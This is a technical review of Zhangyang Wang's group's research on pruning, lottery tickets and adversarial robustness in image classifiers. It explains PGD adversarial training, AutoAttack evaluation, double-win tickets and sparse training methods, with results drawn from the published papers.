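# Zhangyang Wang's research on sparsity, lottery tickets and adversarial robustness

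## What are sparse networks and adversarial robustness, and why might they conflict?

Zhangyang "Atlas" Wang is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to make neural networks smaller and more efficient, and whether the smaller networks stay reliable. He is a tenured associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. According to UT Austin's profile page, *Atlas Wang*, he has been on leave since May 2024, working full-time in New York as research director of XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm. Wang describes his mission on the website of his laboratory, the VITA Group, as understanding and using "low dimensionality", roughly the idea that what a large model does depends on far fewer numbers than the model contains. His main co-authors on the work described here are Tianlong Chen, who appears in the VITA Group's news pages as a doctoral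 student from 2021 to 2023, and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University.

Since 2019 they and their colleagues have asked whether engineers can reduce the computing resources needed to train and run a network without making it easier to fool. They lean towards yes, as the title of one of the group's papers, *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), shows. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers and predates 2025. According to his university page, Wang's research now centres on generative AI and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

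### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed bound, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255, and the usual bound lets an attacker change each value by at most 8. Researchers write this as 8/255 because they rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. A change of this size, about 3% of the range, is hard to see. But the bound applies to each value separately (an ℓ∞ bound), so the attacker may change all 3,072 at once, and many tiny changes that push the model's output in the same direction add up.

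Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two can differ greatly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits to 99.2% standard accuracy. Under a simple attack with a large bound, 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

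Their remedy was to build the attacker into the training objective. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an image x with label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an opponent has picked the worst allowed change δ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

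The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps up the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the bound:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

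Here α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, and Π projects the result back into the allowed range. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a bound of 8 and a step size of 2. A pixel with an original value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. If the attack has already moved it to 127 and the gradient there is positive, the next step gives 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Because only the sign of the gradient matters, gradients of 0.3 and 0.0003 both move the pixel by 2.

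Adversarial training runs PGD on every batch of images, then updates the weights as usual on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Their CIFAR-10 recipe used seven attack steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network, so one update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. That is reason enough for anyone who cares about robustness to want a network that needs less computation.

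### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

The CIFAR-10 network trained with this procedure had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was then measured under several attacks, using the same weights and the same bound throughout. It was 56.1% under FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, a single large step), 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps (PGD-20). Robust accuracy was 86.0% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a separate copy of the network, trained in the ordinary way.

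The reason is that when an attack fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do, after restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and finding no maxima where the loss was unusually high.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can still fail. One weakness is its fixed step size, which often leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre point. Another is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model gives the right class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a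 large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a published defence with nearly this property, and plain PGD measured its robustness much more accurately after they divided its scores by a constant.

Their fix has two parts. Auto-PGD begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. A new loss divides the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival by the gap between the first and third scores. This ratio is 2/4 for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and 20/40 for scores of 50, 30 and 10, so scaling up the scores doesn't help a defender. AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with the old loss, Auto-PGD with the new loss, an attack that seeks the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only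 if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning anything. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. One model scored 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the full set of attacks. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the best models in the comparison all used variants of adversarial training. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. A robustness gain measured only with PGD or a weaker attack therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if it is small.

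### Pruning and lottery tickets

The other half of Wang's question concerns efficiency. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Formally, it multiplies the weights θ, entry by entry, by a mask m, which is a list of zeros and ones. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so at 80% sparsity one weight in five remains. A network with nothing removed is dense. How much pruning saves in practice depends on where the zeros are. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes structured pruning, which removes whole blocks such as channels or layers, from unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Scattered zeros are harder for hardware to exploit, and *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that they start to speed up a device at about 60% sparsity.

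Engineers had long known that they could delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. What they could not do was train the small network from scratch and get the same result. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting values were the missing piece. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, goes like this:

1. Give a dense network random weights θ₀, and keep a copy.
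2. Train it.
3. Remove the smallest of the surviving weights, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset the survivors to their values in θ₀, and go back to step 2.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can train alone from its original weights and match the whole network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin looked for tickets by pruning in rounds, with five rounds leaving 33% of the weights and ten leaving 11%. On small networks for digits and CIFAR-10, they found tickets at 10–20% of full size or less. For one digit classifier, the ticket at 79% sparsity reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network, and the advantage disappeared only at about 96% sparsity. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, the network at 79% sparsity took 2.5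 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The tickets also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, which matters here because adversarial training tends to produce a large one.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a winning ticket. Ma and colleagues, including Wang, Chen and Liu, found none when they required the sparse network to match a dense one trained for long enough with a good learning rate, though they found some under a slightly looser definition. Finding tickets also takes a lot of computation. The same group counted eleven rounds of 160 passes through the data, or 1,760 passes in total, to reach about 90% sparsity, so the savings come only afterwards unless someone can find the mask with less computation. Some later methods reset the weights to values from early in training rather than their initial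 values.

### Reasons to expect a conflict

Pruning reduces a network's capacity, but robustness seems to require more of it. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the small squares that mark how far an attacker can move each point. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. In a related experiment in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), three networks of different sizes, after ordinary training on a two-class problem, all learned boundaries much simpler than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour rule was far more robust.

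Nakkiran (2019) turned this intuition into theorems in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In the simplest example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n input coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. When n is large, the sign of the coordinates' sum predicts the label very accurately. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 316. But if an attacker can move every coordinate by up to one half, the sum can shift by 50,000, which is enough to reverse nearly every prediction. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier on this task can push its error under attack towards zero, however large n grows. A slightly more complicated classifier can, by rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding, which removes the attacker's changes.

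Rounding restores robustness with little computation, so Nakkiran built a second task in which nothing that simple works. One input coordinate reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it, and the classifier must then compute a function that takes exponential time. These examples prove that robust classification can require far more complexity than ordinary classification, but they leave open whether recognising photographs is such a task. They also don't establish how many weights a network can lose before it is too simple to be robust. A network that starts with many more weights than it needs might lose most of them first.

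The first example also shows an advantage of sparsity, because among these simple classifiers, those with fewer weights are more robust, though less accurate. A classifier that reads a single coordinate is right only 51% of the time, but the attacker cannot change its answer, since a shift of one half is too small to flip the sign of +1 or −1. Each extra coordinate adds accuracy but gives the attacker another value to shift.

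Robustness may also require more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, observed, in Nakkiran's summary, that the gap between training and test performance is larger for adversarial loss than for ordinary loss, and gave a theoretical case in which a robust classifier needs polynomially more examples. More examples mean more training, but this is a weaker argument against sparsity itself, because if the trouble is that a large network memorises its altered training images, a smaller one might memorise less.

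Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved a more general result in 2012, that sparse learning algorithms cannot be stable, where stable means that replacing one training example barely changes what the algorithm learns. Suppose two input features carry identical information. A sparse algorithm keeps one and discards the other, and a tiny change in the data can reverse that choice, whereas the same change barely affects an algorithm that spreads weight over both. The theorem concerns changes to the training set, while an adversarial example is a change to a test input, so the theorem supports a conflict between sparsity and adversarial robustness only by analogy.

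### An early result in the other direction

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tested sparse networks and found that moderate sparsity improves robustness but extreme sparsity reduces it. Their theoretical argument starts from a known guarantee that a network's decision cannot change if the input moves less than a certain distance. That distance is the winning class's lead divided by the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink as the input moves. With a lead of 6 and a rate of 3, the image is safe within a distance of 2. They proved that an upper limit on this rate falls, on average, as the share of zero weights rises. This makes a benefit plausible but doesn't guarantee one, because the proof assumes that the zeros are placed at random, which magnitude pruning doesn't do, and because removing weights can also shrink the lead.

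In the experiments, they pruned digit and CIFAR-10 networks step by step, retraining after each cut. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then dropped, sometimes sharply and before standard accuracy changed. They also tested two heavily pruned digit classifiers from a 2016 pruning paper that Guo had co-written, along with the dense originals. DeepFool, one of the attacks, looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer, so a network is more robust if the change has to be larger.

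| Network | Sparsity | Robust accuracy under FGSM | Average distance DeepFool needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 appears more robust than the original under one attack and less robust under the other, while the pruned LeNet-5 is less robust under both. A further experiment left the weights alone and pushed more of the network's internal signals to zero. As the share of inactive units in LeNet-300-100 rose from 45% to 76% to 95%, robust accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, then fell to 21.0%. Standard accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point throughout, so measuring it alone would have missed both the gain and the loss in robustness.

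It is unclear how strong this evidence is. Guo and colleagues used FGSM, a randomised version of it, DeepFool and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, but neither PGD nor AutoAttack, and FGSM overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network by ten points. Guo and colleagues also noted that two other groups who examined pruned networks at about the same time drew opposite conclusions. Finally, Guo and colleagues trained all of their networks on unaltered images. The argument from capacity should apply most strongly to sparse networks trained on adversarial examples, because they have to learn a harder task with fewer weights.

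## Does robustness gained in pre-training survive fine-tuning and pruning?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and anyone who wants robust networks for several tasks has to repeat it for each one. Engineers routinely pre-train one network on a broad task and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task they care about. If robustness carried over, one large pre-training run could serve many smaller fine-tuning runs. If it also survived pruning, the resulting networks would need less computation to run. Wang's group tested the first idea in 2020 and the second in 2022, both times mostly on small images.

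### Adversarial pre-training without labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used self-supervised pre-training, in which a network solves puzzles made from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. They tried three puzzles:

- **Selfie** blanks out patches of an image, and the network picks the patch that belongs in a given gap.
- **Rotation** turns the image by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network works out by how much.
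- **Jigsaw** cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network identifies the shuffle.

Adversarial pre-training is adversarial training that uses the puzzle's answer as the label instead of the image's class, so PGD changes pixels to make the network get the puzzle wrong.

Chen and colleagues crossed three kinds of pre-training (none, ordinary and adversarial) with four kinds of fine-tuning. Partial fine-tuning freezes the pre-trained layers and trains only the rest, while full fine-tuning retrains everything, and either can use ordinary or adversarial training. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, which took its first three blocks from pre-training and started the rest from random weights. Both stages used the CIFAR-10 training images, so pre-training added no data. The paper reports eight of the twelve combinations, with robust accuracy under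 PGD-20 at a bound of 8/255:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| None | Full, adversarial | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Ordinary | Full, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Partial, ordinary | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
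| Adversarial | Full, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |

Ordinary full fine-tuning removed all the robustness gained from adversarial pre-training. Freezing the pre-trained layers saved a little of it, between 3% and 18% depending on the pre-training task. Chen and colleagues had to repeat adversarial training during fine-tuning to get a usefully robust classifier.

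In their headline result, the Selfie figure in the last row, robust accuracy rose from 47.22% to 51.05% and standard accuracy from 84.72% to 86.02%, while fine-tuning reached its best point after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 99. But ordinary pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning did about as well, averaging 50.77% robust accuracy over the three puzzles, compared with 50.35% for adversarial pre-training. Adversarial pre-training was ahead by 0.6 points on Selfie and behind on the other two. It was also barely faster, at 50, 46 and 48 epochs compared with 60, 45 and 46. Pre-training with random noise instead of attacks gave 50.23% with Selfie and 51.25% with Rotation. Most of the gain therefore comes from pre-training of any kind, and little or none from making it adversarial. Chen and colleagues do conclude that adversarial fine-tuning contributes most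 of the robustness, but they credit robust pre-training with the speed-up, which the table doesn't support.

Even the gain from pre-training in general may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues used standard accuracy to choose which epoch's weights to keep. Late in adversarial training, robust test accuracy often falls while standard accuracy holds steady or improves, a problem known as robust overfitting. The baseline, taken at epoch 99, may have lost robustness that it had at epoch 50. The epoch counts also exclude pre-training. The tables have no error bars, and the paper reports no AutoAttack results. The Jigsaw result in the last row is given as 48.83% elsewhere in the paper, and the discrepancy is as large as some of the effects discussed here.

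There is better evidence that pre-training makes a model robust to a wider range of attacks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier trained a model on the rotation puzzle and classification together, in one adversarial run. Compared with that method, the two-stage version with Rotation had 0.74 points lower robust accuracy under PGD, but 1.03 to 6.53 points higher under each of twelve attacks that neither method had trained on. Increasing the pre-training set from 30,000 to 150,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 49.64% to 50.61%.

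### Combining the three puzzles

The three fine-tuned networks had similar robust accuracy but different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues altered test images to fool the Selfie network and succeeded with 49% of them. The same altered images fooled each of the other two networks only 39% of the time. The images that fooled the Rotation network also differed partly from those that fooled the Jigsaw network. These differences suggested combining the pre-training puzzles.

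One method pre-trains a single shared network on all three at once. Each puzzle gets its own attack δ⁽ⁱ⁾, and the attacks together maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell_i(\theta, x+\delta^{(i)}) + \lambda \log\det(G^\top G)$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on puzzle i, λ sets the weight of the second term, and each column of G is the gradient of one puzzle's loss with respect to the image, scaled to length 1. The second term is a penalty for similar gradients. With only two gradients at an angle φ, the determinant is sin²φ, so the term is 0 when they are at right angles, −0.29 at 60 degrees and −3.50 at 10 degrees. Because it sits inside the maximisation, it steers the attacks towards different directions, and the network has to defend against a more varied set. (Read literally, the formula also rewards the network for making the gradients similar, since the network minimises what the attacks maximise.)

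After adversarial fine-tuning, this network reached 52.22% robust accuracy, compared with 49.53% for the same set-up without the penalty. Its standard accuracy was 83.00%, three points below that of the network pre-trained on Selfie alone.

The other method is simpler but needs more computation. Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of the three separately fine-tuned networks and got 54.64% robust accuracy, the best in the paper, with 86.04% standard accuracy. This takes 144 epochs of fine-tuning and three networks at test time. The paper's main tables lack the obvious control, an average of three networks with ordinary pre-training, which might have done as well.

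### Pruning a pre-trained network

Tianlong Chen also led the 2022 study that added pruning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, asked whether a sparse part of a pre-trained network could replace the whole as a starting point for new tasks. They called a subnetwork a double-win ticket if, starting from its pre-trained weights, it matches the dense network in three ways:

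1. standard accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning;
2. standard accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning;
3. robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

None of the conditions for a double-win ticket requires robustness after ordinary fine-tuning, which the 2020 results had shown to be hopeless. The ticket keeps the dense network's ability to become robust on a new task, but it doesn't transfer robustness itself.

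Chen and colleagues compared three versions of a dense ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training using PGD, and one with "fast" adversarial training, which takes a single attack step from a random starting point. They searched for tickets by iterative magnitude pruning on ImageNet, resetting the surviving weights to their pre-trained values after each round. They then fine-tuned the subnetworks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers).

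At the usual 20% per round, eleven rounds leave 0.8¹¹ of the weights, or 8.59%, which is 91.41% sparsity. Ten rounds give 89.26% and eight give 83.22%. The sparsest double-win tickets were:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary pre-training | Fast adversarial pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.26% | 89.26% | 91.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.79% | 79.03% | 83.22% |
| SVHN | 0.00% | 79.03% | 96.48% |

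Adversarial pre-training allowed one more round of pruning than ordinary pre-training on CIFAR-10 and two more on CIFAR-100. The difference was largest on SVHN, where ordinary pre-training yielded no sparse ticket. The SVHN figure for fast adversarial pre-training is uncertain because the paper also gives a range for this method that starts at 20%.

A higher sparsity in these results doesn't by itself mean a more robust network. A subnetwork counts as "matching" if it comes within one standard deviation of its own dense model, over three runs. Each column therefore has a different target, which is easier to reach when the dense model performs poorly or varies a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues also compared accuracies directly, and found that subnetworks from adversarial pre-training were generally the best when fine-tuned on all the data.

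The dense network was sometimes a weak baseline. With adversarial pre-training, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 was 47.11%, while the subnetwork at 89.26% sparsity had 56.00%. Pruning may have helped, perhaps by limiting overfitting, but a dense network that had avoided overfitting would have been a harder test. To rule out that the sparse networks only seemed robust because their gradients were uninformative, Chen and colleagues attacked them with images prepared on another robust network. The sparse network again did better, 62.79% to 55.54%. At 93.13% sparsity, however, robust accuracy was almost the same under the direct attack (60.05%) as under the transferred attack (60.09%). This is odd, because an attack that uses a network's own gradients should do more damage. AutoAttack would have been a better check than transferred images.

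### Which weights to keep, and how to find them

The success of double-win tickets depended on which weights were kept, not only on how many. When Chen and colleagues removed weights at random from the adversarially pre-trained network, they found double-win tickets only up to 20% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

The search for tickets could be quite crude. Ordinary retraining between rounds found tickets at the same maximum sparsities, 91.41% and 83.22%, as retraining on adversarial images, which Chen and colleagues had expected to preserve more of the network's robustness. Ordinary retraining also takes much less computation, because the adversarial version needed three attack steps for every update. Pruning all at once, with no retraining on ImageNet, reached 89.26% and 79.03%, just one pruning round short in each case. The full search took 30 epochs per round, or 330 passes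 through ImageNet for eleven rounds. For most purposes, pruning all at once looks like the better choice, though Chen and colleagues treat it mainly as an inferior baseline.

The kind of pre-training had a large effect on which weights survived. At 73.79% sparsity, any two of the three masks had less than 20% overlap, meaning that of the weights kept by at least one mask, less than 20% were kept by both. Two random masks of that sparsity would overlap by about 15%. At 97.19% sparsity, the mask from ordinary pre-training had the most kernels (small blocks of weights) that were completely empty, which hardware can skip. The zeros in the robust tickets were more scattered, so these tickets may run more slowly at the same sparsity.

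Chen and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 10% and 1% of the data. Both kinds of robust pre-training generally beat ordinary pre-training, although on SVHN the advantage disappeared at high sparsity. Sparse tickets had up to 8.97 points more robust accuracy than their dense counterpart after adversarial pre-training, and up to 0.79 points more after fast adversarial pre-training. At medium sparsity, the weaker, fast method beat full adversarial pre-training by up to 8.36 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.49 on SVHN, but it did worse at higher sparsity. Chen and colleagues suggested that networks pre-trained with the fast method settle in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less. These are maximum differences across many sparsity levels, so typical gains were smaller.

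Another group, Fu, Yu and colleagues, showed in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) that a mask can produce robustness without pre-trained weights. They left a network's weights at their random starting values and used adversarial training only to learn which ones to keep. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 at 80% sparsity came within 2.08 points of the dense, adversarially trained network's robust accuracy under PGD-20. The weights are never trained, but the adversarial search for the mask still needs seven attack steps per update. Fu and colleagues also ran the search on trained networks. Adversarially trained networks gave the most robust tickets, while networks with ordinary training gave less robust ones than random weights did. Ordinary training seems to be a poor start when only the mask can change, although it was a good one in the 2020 experiments, where adversarial fine-tuning could change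 every weight.

### Larger models and harder tasks

These experiments used models that are small by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports adversarial pre-training more strongly than the CIFAR-10 results did, with one substantial exception.

This is partly because CIFAR-10 is an easy test. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial fine-tuning to six networks with ordinary pre-training and found that it often failed outright. A Swin transformer (an attention-based image network) fine-tuned to distinguish 100 kinds of aircraft ended with 7.7% standard accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD at a bound of 4/255. The attacks prevented it from learning the task until more than halfway through training. Starting with unaltered images and gradually raising the bound, as they proposed, lifted robust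 accuracy to 32.0%, but an adversarially pre-trained Swin reached 56.5% without this gradual increase.

The gap depends on the task. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it was 24 points on aircraft even with the gradual schedule (62.0% versus 38.0%), but under six points on Caltech256, whose objects are easy to distinguish (67.1% versus 61.5%). That may be why the 2020 study, which had ten distinct classes and used the same set for pre-training and fine-tuning, found no benefit.

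The gains are also large in models that combine vision and language. Many of these use CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Earlier defences briefly fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP with adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (Zeyu Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial training throughout pre-training on web-scale data. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the resulting encoder correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for the best of the fine-tuned encoders. Standard accuracy was nearly identical, at 74.8% and 74.9%. But the new encoder was larger and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training.

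Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by testing encoders of the same size inside LLaVA, an image-and-text model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They scored its captions by similarity to human ones and attacked the model with a strong multi-stage version of Auto-PGD at 8/255. With ordinary CLIP, the average score fell from 100.3 on unaltered images to 1.1 under attack. The score under attack was 13.0 with the better of two CLIP encoders made robust by fine-tuning, and 41.6 with one adversarially pre-trained on web-scale data. A larger encoder pre-trained the same way scored about 44, so robust pre-training still helped at the larger size, though the extra size added little.

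Here robustness survived ordinary fine-tuning, because the usual LLaVA recipe freezes the robust image encoder and trains only the parts after it. When Malik and colleagues added adversarial training at this stage, the score rose slightly to 43.5, but it fell to 35.1 when they let the encoder change too. With ordinary CLIP as the starting point, adversarial training at this stage made things worse, cutting the score on unaltered images to 54.8 and the score under the strongest attack to zero. Zeyu Wang and colleagues found the same, so training the later layers apparently can't make up for a fragile encoder.

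*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pre-trained image networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, fine-tuned on six small datasets. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when it changed only the final layer. After 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pre-training came first, and the best adversarially pre-trained network came ninth. Going from medium to large networks improved scores by 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training but only 12% with adversarial pre-training, partly because the medium-sized adversarially pre-trained networks were already good.

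This fits the 2020 finding that a long enough adversarial fine-tuning run makes robust pre-training unnecessary, but it is hard to reconcile with the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues saw after the same number of epochs. The *Guide* optimised its settings separately for every configuration, which may explain some of the difference. Data probably explains some of the rest, since all five robust networks were trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, while the winner was trained on the much larger version with about 22,000 classes. The ranking also combines accuracy on unaltered images, under three kinds of adversarial attack and under everyday corruptions such as blur, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness alone.

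There is some theoretical support for robust pre-training when the weights never change afterwards. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, with no fine-tuning. After adversarial pre-training on a family of tasks, the model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on each new one, using only unaltered examples. It does need more examples than ordinary prediction requires. Ordinary pre-training doesn't achieve this robustness even with unlimited data. The tasks are artificial, and each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points.

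These newer studies are about dense networks, so they don't show whether double-win tickets exist in models of LLaVA's size. The frozen-encoder results suggest a demanding way to look for them, which is to prune a robust encoder, freeze its remaining weights, and measure how much robustness is left.

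## Does sparsity during adversarial training make a network more robust?

Some of the double-win tickets were far more robust than their dense counterparts, possibly because pruning had limited overfitting. Wang's group tested that idea in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, also from 2022. They made networks sparse before or during adversarial training, with no pre-training on other data, and compared them with a dense network. The two wins in the title are less computation and a smaller robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images.

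### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs too long, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Longer ordinary training rarely does harm. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate (the size of each weight update) by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images, under ten steps of PGD, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on the altered training images kept falling. Standard accuracy rose slightly over the same period. Robust accuracy fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 on ImageNet, where the bound was 4/255.

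The remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that score best. Using 1,000 such images, Rice and colleagues selected ResNet-18 weights with 53.1% robust test accuracy, 0.2 points below the best weights from that run. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that was then among the best.

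No other remedy, used alone, did better than early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero by penalizing their total size, gave a final robust accuracy of 47.0%, six points below early stopping. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%. Wider networks overfitted too, but their peak robust accuracy was higher. A smaller network is therefore not an obvious remedy, and any new remedy has to be compared with a dense network trained with early stopping.

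### Robust Bird

Robust Bird looks for a lottery ticket near the start of ordinary training, so it avoids the repeated rounds of iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the dense network on unaltered images.
2. After each epoch, work out which weights pruning would remove (the smallest 80%, say), but leave them in place.
3. Compare this mask with the one from the previous epoch.
4. When the distance between successive masks has stayed below a threshold of 0.1 for several epochs, stop and fix the mask.
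5. Reset the surviving weights to their original random values and train the subnetwork adversarially.

This works because the pattern of large and small weights settles within the first few epochs. Judging from the totals in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, the search takes about 2% as much computation as a full adversarial training run on the dense network. The usual alternative is to finish the dense run, prune once and train again, which takes 25% more computation than the dense run alone.

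Training on unaltered images can produce a good mask for a robust network. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, masks from ordinary training led to 25.8% robust accuracy, compared with 25.3% for masks from PGD training. This is consistent with the double-win experiments, where ordinary retraining between rounds produced tickets just as sparse as adversarial retraining did.

### Flying Bird and Flying Bird+

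Robust Bird cannot restore a weight once it has fixed the mask. Flying Bird starts adversarial training immediately, from a random mask, and changes the connections as it trains. Every 2,000 updates, or about every six epochs, it removes the smallest remaining weights and restores the same number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. A missing weight still has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. Restored weights start at zero and then train normally.

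The share of remaining weights exchanged starts at 50% and shrinks over time. In a layer of 1,000 weights at 80% sparsity, 200 remain. The first exchange would remove 100 of them and restore 100 others, so sparsity stays at 80%.

Flying Bird+ lets the removal and regrowth rates differ. After each epoch, it uses held-out images instead of test images to measure the robust generalization gap and the robust loss. If the gap has widened in most of the last five epochs, which suggests overfitting, the next exchange removes slightly more weights than it restores. If the loss has stopped improving, which suggests underfitting, the method raises the regrowth rate.

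The sparsity of a Flying Bird+ network can therefore change during training, and the 80% in its results seems to be only the starting value. Flying Bird+ at 80% needs half as many FLOPs (arithmetic operations) per image as Flying Bird at 80%, and fewer than Flying Bird at 90%, so the finished network is probably sparser than 90%. The paper's labels are too inconsistent to confirm this, because one table lists a result under "80% initial sparsity" and another lists the same result under 90%.

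### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested against PGD-20. "Best" is the test result for the weights that early stopping would choose, and "final" is the result after the last epoch. All the sparse networks below have a nominal sparsity of 80%, and the small dense network is narrower, with the same number of weights as the sparse ones.

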